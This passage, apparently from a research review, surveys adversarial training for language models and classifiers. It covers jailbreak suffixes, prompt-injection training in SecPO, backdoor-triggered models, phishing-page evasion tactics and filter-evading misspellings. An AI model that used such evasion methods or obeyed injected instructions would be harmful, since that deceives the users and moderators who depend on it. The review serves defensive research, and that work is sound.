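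Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) made a second comparison at equal refusal rates in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, using a different source of text. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, to write prompts that would naturally lead to a given harmful answer. They kept the 16 most effective of 1,000 prompts for each harmful behaviour and applied CAT to them. On Llama3-8B, at least one attack succeeded on 88% of 100 harmful requests after CAT alone, 88% after training on the new prompts alone, and 36% after both. The models trained with CAT alone and with both had the same XSTest score.

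The strongest test attack wrote prompts by the same method used in training, which favoured the combined model. The same attack succeeded 77% of the time against a MixAT model also trained on suffixes, while no other attack in the study exceeded 4%. A model can thus look highly robust until someone tests it with a new search method, as also happened with the Android detectors trained on APG.

Hu and colleagues attribute MixAT's failure to training on suffixes that look nothing like natural text. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because only 10% of the training examples in that version of MixAT contain suffixes. Another 45% are fluent rewordings and 45% are plain requests, and all have perturbed embeddings. Hu and colleagues have better evidence from training on different prompts chosen from the same 1,000. With refusal held equal, training on the 16 most effective prompts gave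 78% robustness, compared with 39% for the 16 least effective. Anyone could have typed the prompts in either set. Lucas and colleagues had found the same with random edits to program files.

### Do the two kinds of attack move a model the same way?

No study seems to have measured directly whether embedding perturbations and real prompts shift a model's activations in the same direction. Dékány and colleagues came closest, using a separate text encoder to turn six versions of one harmful request into vectors and measuring the cosine similarity between them. The version that was both reworded and perturbed was the least similar to the original and, overall, closer to the suffix versions. But they tested only one request, and the cosines compare whole prompts rather than the changes made to them.

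A direct test would subtract the original prompt's activations from those of the perturbed and the reworded prompts, then measure the cosine similarity between the two differences. A high similarity could still be misleading. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites earlier work which found that a single direction in a model's activations controls refusal. If so, successful attacks would all move activations along that direction, even if they differed in other ways. The hardening study's text measurements have the same problem.

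Other evidence suggests that the cosine similarity between a model's internal activations is a poor predictor of its behaviour. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) reports that in language models with hidden triggers that switch their behaviour, activations for completely different behaviours sometimes had a cosine above 0.99. Activations for identical harmful answers, with and without the trigger, could have a cosine near 0 or even −1.

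*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation of why embedding training helps, and the explanation doesn't rely on matching directions. The paper analyses a simplified, linear version of a language model that solves regression problems. It proves an upper limit on the error that an adversarial suffix can cause, and this limit falls as the embedding perturbations in training get larger. The proof covers suffixes, which CAT defends against well in practice, but not rewording.

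*Latent Personality Alignment* is a more extreme case. It trains on statements about personality that never mention harmful requests, using perturbations that push the model towards agreeing with undesirable statements. The paper reports robustness comparable to ordinary LAT with a thousandth of the samples. If this result holds up, training examples don't need to resemble attacks in either subject or direction.

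### Instructions hidden in data

Embedding training has worked less well against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that a model reads while working for someone else. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) found that perturbing embeddings was faster than searching for adversarial text but not effective. One possible reason is that the model has to learn to ignore an instruction because of where it appears, and small shifts in the embeddings don't produce the new framings that attackers invent.

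The researchers trained on real text instead. For each example, another language model proposed eight injections per round for 30 rounds, and training used whichever came closest to working on the current model. They then tested the models with search methods left out of training. One method, allowed up to 800 attempts per task, succeeded 89.1% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B trained on fixed templates and 29.2% of the time against the version trained on attacks found by search.

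Changing the loss cut the attack success rate further, to 12.3%. The older loss kept the model close to the undefended model's behaviour on the attacked input, which the defenders wanted to remove. The new loss instead uses the undefended model's behaviour on the same input without the injection. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was trained on the searched attacks already found for Llama. Training on them lowered the success rate from 93.7% to 60.9%, and the new loss lowered it to 13.3%, so the loss mattered more for this model than the choice of training examples.

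Refusals don't explain these gains. In a test of AI agents, the hardened and undefended Qwen models both completed 71.7% of harmless tasks, and the hardened model's average score on six other benchmarks hardly changed. However, Chen and colleagues found excessive refusals in some commercial models designed for security.

The training also protected the model against injected instructions written on images, a form of attack it had never trained on. None of 1,600 attempts succeeded against the hardened Qwen model, while the undefended model and the one trained on fixed templates failed 77% to 100% of the time. Pixels and text tokens have almost nothing in common as inputs, so any resemblance that helped must lie in what the instructions ask for or how the model represents them. The injections that still work on the hardened model often resemble social engineering, presenting an unauthorised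 action as a necessary step in the user's task.

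## What attackers do in practice and how people judge adversarial text

Almost every experiment so far tested models against attacks that researchers built, such as TextFooler, FENCE and AIMED. If real attackers use quite different methods, hardening a model against these tools may do little to protect it in practice.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for adversarial examples outside the laboratory. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022. The term "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

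The researchers then studied a cybersecurity company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to compare screenshots of web pages with the sites that phishers imitate. When the detector is uncertain about a page, it refers it to human analysts. In July 2022 this happened 9,174 times for the 40 most imitated sites. Two of the researchers inspected the screenshots until they had found 100 possible adversarial examples, which required looking at about 4,600 pages. Most of the pages they discarded were just unlike the detector's training data, for example because a company had a new logo.

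| Tactic | Pages (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping or repeated forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades, and none of them requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues think the attackers are unlikely to have computed any, but acknowledge that only the attackers could confirm this. In their conference slides, they wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers compute gradients.

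The sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it excludes any that fooled the detector into passing them as harmless. An attack that stops as soon as it crosses the decision boundary would probably leave the detector uncertain and so could appear in the sample, but a more aggressive one might not. People looking at screenshots can also miss very small changes to pixels. The study is therefore good evidence that simple tactics are common, but weaker evidence that gradient-based ones are rare.

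Removing or blurring a logo greatly changes the pixels in a small part of the screenshot. This is closer to the rectangles Wu and colleagues used in training than to PGD's slight change to every pixel.

### Larger samples and successful evasions

For *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024) collected 451,514 phishing pages from July 2021 to July 2023, starting from reported phishing addresses instead of one detector's uncertain cases. They tested seven detectors and examined 6,000 failures by hand. Some attackers had removed the login form that a detector looks for. Others had made logos and pages resemble harmless ones in the detector's feature space, or made simple changes such as recolouring a logo or writing "facebook" in capitals.

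This sample includes pages that detectors missed entirely, but a missed page isn't always an attempt at evasion. Some detectors failed because a company had changed its logo since their designers compiled the reference images. The sample also under-represents unusual attacks. The researchers' crawler could open only 6.1 million of 15.7 million reported addresses, and they kept only groups of more than 20 screenshots, which could easily exclude a new technique that few attackers had adopted.

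The clearest cases of successful evasion come from *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, in which Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied ten months of phishing emails that had passed every security layer at five companies before recipients reported them. The collection therefore leaves out emails that also fooled their recipients. To analyse the emails, the researchers had to build a system that could overcome cloaking, in which a website hides its malicious content from automated scanners. When cloaking works, the detector receives the features of a harmless page, so adversarial training on those features cannot help.

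### Why attackers use simple methods

One reason is that attackers often can't see or query the model. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as four layers, which check for automation, illegitimate account access, suspicious activity and, finally, forbidden content. A blocked attacker usually can't tell which layer was responsible. Sending many trial versions in a short time is likely to trigger the first layer before any of them reaches the content classifier. Many of the attacks in earlier sections need a score or verdict after every attempt, so they assume more access than such an attacker has.

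The same problem affects the botnet experiment. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It describes blind changes to traffic, which need no access to the model, as the most practical attacks. FENCE may produce traffic that a botnet could send, but it does so by following the detector's gradient, which the botnet's operators would seldom be able to do. Robustness to FENCE should still help against blind changes if they fall within the range of changes FENCE can make.

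Effort matters as well as access. In a 2021 competition, contestants had to alter ten phishing pages to evade seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams succeeded on every page against every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries. The competition ranked them by queries, but counting human time would change the order. The winning team was two people who finished on the last of 42 days, while the third-placed contestant worked alone and finished on day 12. The fourth team probably automated its search, which took many queries but little labour. A real attacker with no query limit might well prefer that approach.

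Apruzzese and colleagues also quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, who says that the expensive part for a criminal is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no obvious "watermarks", not computing an adversarial example. By that standard, AIMED would be a poor criminal tool, because it left the same traces in every malware example.

This could change as AI models do more of the work. The phishing samples with known dates end in July 2023, so they are a poor guide to attackers who use current models to write pages or automate a search. If such models replace weeks of expert labour, attacks that were impractical in 2021 may become common.

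### How readers judge word substitutions

A realistic text attack may also have to fool people. A fake review has to persuade its readers after it passes the filter. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, tested nine word-substitution attacks on 378 adults, about half recruited through a crowdsourcing platform. The texts were film and service reviews of up to 50 words, and the attacks had fooled DistilBERT models, the type used in the hardening study.

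Each participant first read five altered and five original texts in random order. For each one, they judged whether the review was positive or negative, how clear it was, and whether a computer had altered it. They then saw four more altered texts, were told how many words had been changed in each, and had to pick out those words. Finally, they compared these four texts with the originals. The table shows the results for the two attacks that the hardening study used.

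| Text | Sentiment label matches the original (%) | Suspected of computer alteration (%) | Clarity (1 to 4) | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.8 | 21.4 | 3.44 | – |
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 61.5 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 65.5 | 2.26 | 2.09 |
| All nine attacks | 71.9 | 60.3 | 2.60 | 2.11 |

TextFooler's output did not differ significantly from the original texts in sentiment, but readers suspected it almost three times as often. They also found 55% of its changed words when they knew how many to look for. The hardening study's automatic proofreader had let most of TextFooler's examples through. The two studies used different texts, but the gap suggests that a proofreader is a poor substitute for human readers.

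The survey may overstate how suspicious people are of altered texts, because participants had been told that a program had changed some of them. People scrolling through reviews would probably be less alert. The 21.4% rate for original texts gives a baseline for false suspicion, but doesn't correct for the extra attention. The survey also gave equal weight to lightly and heavily altered texts, which may not match the mix an attack normally produces.

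These results make TextFooler a defensible reference for the hardening study if the attacker only needs to get the same opinion past an automated filter, but a weaker one if readers must also believe that a person wrote the text. DeepWordBug's misspellings look suspicious too, so the two attacks differ less in plausibility than the labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" imply.

Readers disagreed with the original label for a quarter of the texts altered by PWWS, compared with about a ninth of unaltered ones. The hardening study counted a model as wrong whenever its answer differed from the original label. Some of those errors may have been reasonable readings of a sentence whose meaning had changed, so the models may have been somewhat more robust to PWWS than their scores suggest.

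### Misspellings that people write online

People who want to get abusive language past a filter often respell words. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, collected more than 600,000 such variants, including "dirrrty" and "republikan", from 18 million sentences. Their method groups words that sound alike and differ by a few characters. They also built an attack, ANTHRO, that replaces influential words with whichever human-written variant most reduces a model's confidence in the correct answer.

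They also checked how many machine-made misspellings of offensive words occur in real comments. For Reddit, they used five common offensive words and counted a misspelling only if at least 50 people had used it. For news sites, they searched 34 million comments for misspellings of more than 3,000 words.

| Attack | Variants found on Reddit (%) | Variants found in news comments (%) |
|---|---|---|
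| DeepWordBug | 0 | 0.27 |
| VIPER | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| TextBugger | 51.6 | 7.1 |
| ANTHRO | 82.4 | 55.7 |

ANTHRO's lead is unsurprising because it copies what people write. The zero for DeepWordBug may not apply to the hardening study, because Le and colleagues describe a version that swaps letters for lookalike symbols, while that study's version produced misspellings such as "pKorly". TextBugger, which swaps letters or replaces them with neighbouring ones, may be a closer comparison. About half of its variants were in use on Reddit, but few appeared in news comments.

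This complicates the choice of TextFooler as the realistic attack. In content moderation, people do alter characters, as DeepWordBug does, though it may rarely produce the spellings they choose. TextFooler replaces words with synonyms, which are real words but a different kind of change. The data don't measure which kind is more common among people evading filters, because a search for similar-sounding spellings can't find synonyms.

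Not every odd spelling is an attack. Someone who writes "democRATs" may be expressing contempt with no thought of a filter. *CRYPTEXT* (2023) therefore defines a text perturbation without requiring that it fool a model. Such spellings can still cause errors. *NoisyHate* (Ye and Le, 2023) tested moderation models on perturbations that social media users had written and found that these perturbations remained effective against both research models and a commercial service.

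Simple preprocessing reveals a larger difference between these attacks than training does. When Le and colleagues converted accented letters and lookalike symbols back to ordinary letters and ran a spelling corrector, DeepWordBug's success rate fell to between 1% and 4%, while ANTHRO's was still 60% to 91%. A defender with such a filter would gain little from training on lookalike symbols.

Training on human-written spellings helped defend against ANTHRO. Le and colleagues collected variant spellings from a separate set of news comments and added texts altered with them to the training data. ANTHRO's success rate against BERT, a widely used language model, then fell from 71–82% to 30–41% across three datasets. The training gave less protection when the attacker could also choose from TextBugger's misspellings, with success on the toxic-comments data falling only from 82% to 72%.

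A model that used only the sound of each word did even better against ANTHRO, which succeeded 2% to 15% of the time. But the combined attack succeeded against this model 86% of the time on toxic comments. Training a model on text altered by DeepWordBug or TextFooler and testing it on human-written spellings would show directly whether either attack is a useful stand-in for what people do.

### Synthetic questions against human adversaries

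Researchers can test question-answering models with people as the attackers. In *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation*, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) began with 30,000 questions that crowdworkers had written to fool earlier models. They trained a language model on these and 10,000 ordinary questions, then used it to generate hundreds of thousands of new questions about Wikipedia passages. They checked the answers with six question-answering models and corrected or discarded questions on which the models disagreed.

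The final test was a randomised trial in which each crowdworker faced one of four models without knowing which. Workers earned 20 cents per question, plus 50 cents for each valid question the model got wrong.

| Training data | Questions that fooled the model (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 20.7 |
| Plus human adversarial questions | 17.6 |
| Plus 314,811 synthetic questions | 8.8 |
| Plus 1.5 million further synthetic questions | 12.3 |

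Synthetic questions halved the error rate, but adding far more of them from new passages gave a worse result. The last two models performed almost equally on fixed sets of adversarial questions. The synthetic data had improved scores on those sets by only a few points, so the scores showed little of how much harder the model had become to fool.

These questions, unlike PGD's impossible vectors, are readable text that a person could have typed, and the model that wrote them had learned from human adversaries. To measure how much that mattered, the researchers trained question-answering models on equal numbers of synthetic questions from different sources. They scored the models by F1, which here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one.

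A model trained on synthetic questions scored 32.3 F1 on human questions written to fool BERT when the question generator had been trained only on ordinary questions, and 44.1 when it had also been trained on adversarial ones. On ordinary questions the difference was only about two points, so better writing alone doesn't explain the gain. Resemblance to human attacks seems to have helped, which fits Dyrmishi's proposal to use a few realistic examples to guide attacks that take little compute. Synthetic questions didn't fully replace the human-written adversarial questions, though, since a model trained on those reached 65.3.

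### Preparing for attacks that nobody has recorded

Field evidence is better at showing what attackers can already do than what they never do. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) explains that the AI Incident Database relies on submissions from journalists, users and researchers. The database will therefore miss evasions that nobody notices. Companies may also not be looking very hard for attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2020 survey of 28 companies in which most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about attacks on machine learning.

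Existing records of real attacks seldom let anyone measure how closely adversarial examples resemble them in feature space. Computing a perturbation requires both the original object and the altered one, but an attacker publishes only the altered one. Apruzzese and colleagues released screenshots of their 100 phishing pages, but not the detector's features or any earlier versions of the pages.

Logos can avoid this problem because the company's genuine logo can serve as the original. Ji and colleagues have released their phishing pages and retrained models. A researcher could measure how each phisher's logo differs from the genuine one in a model's feature space, then compare the direction and size of that change with those of the change PGD makes. The researcher could also harden one copy of the model on the phishers' changes and another on PGD's, then test both on later phishing pages.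 This would extend the hardening study's design to attacks that phishers actually used.

Attackers also respond to defences, so simple tactics may be popular now only because they still work. Ji and colleagues altered logos with gradient-based methods and found that the changes fooled other detectors too, so an attacker might not need access to the target. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search by trying random changes. The Android results make this plausible, since adding even randomly chosen pieces of benign code often evaded the detector.

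Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies don't need robust models and give a simple rule for when the protection is worth the lost accuracy. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, that all errors are equally harmful and that hardening is free. A robust model is then worthwhile if it loses less than A × p in accuracy. With 95% accuracy and attacks making up 1% of inputs, it must lose less than 0.95 percentage points.

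The result depends heavily on how much damage a missed attack does. If it does ten times as much damage as an ordinary error, the same calculation allows a loss of about 8.7 points. Field studies give only a rough idea of p, and p may rise once attackers discover that a model is easy to fool. The rule also assumes that the robust model stops attacks about as well as it handles ordinary inputs. Synthetic training that protects only against other synthetic examples would not meet that condition, even if it caused very little loss.
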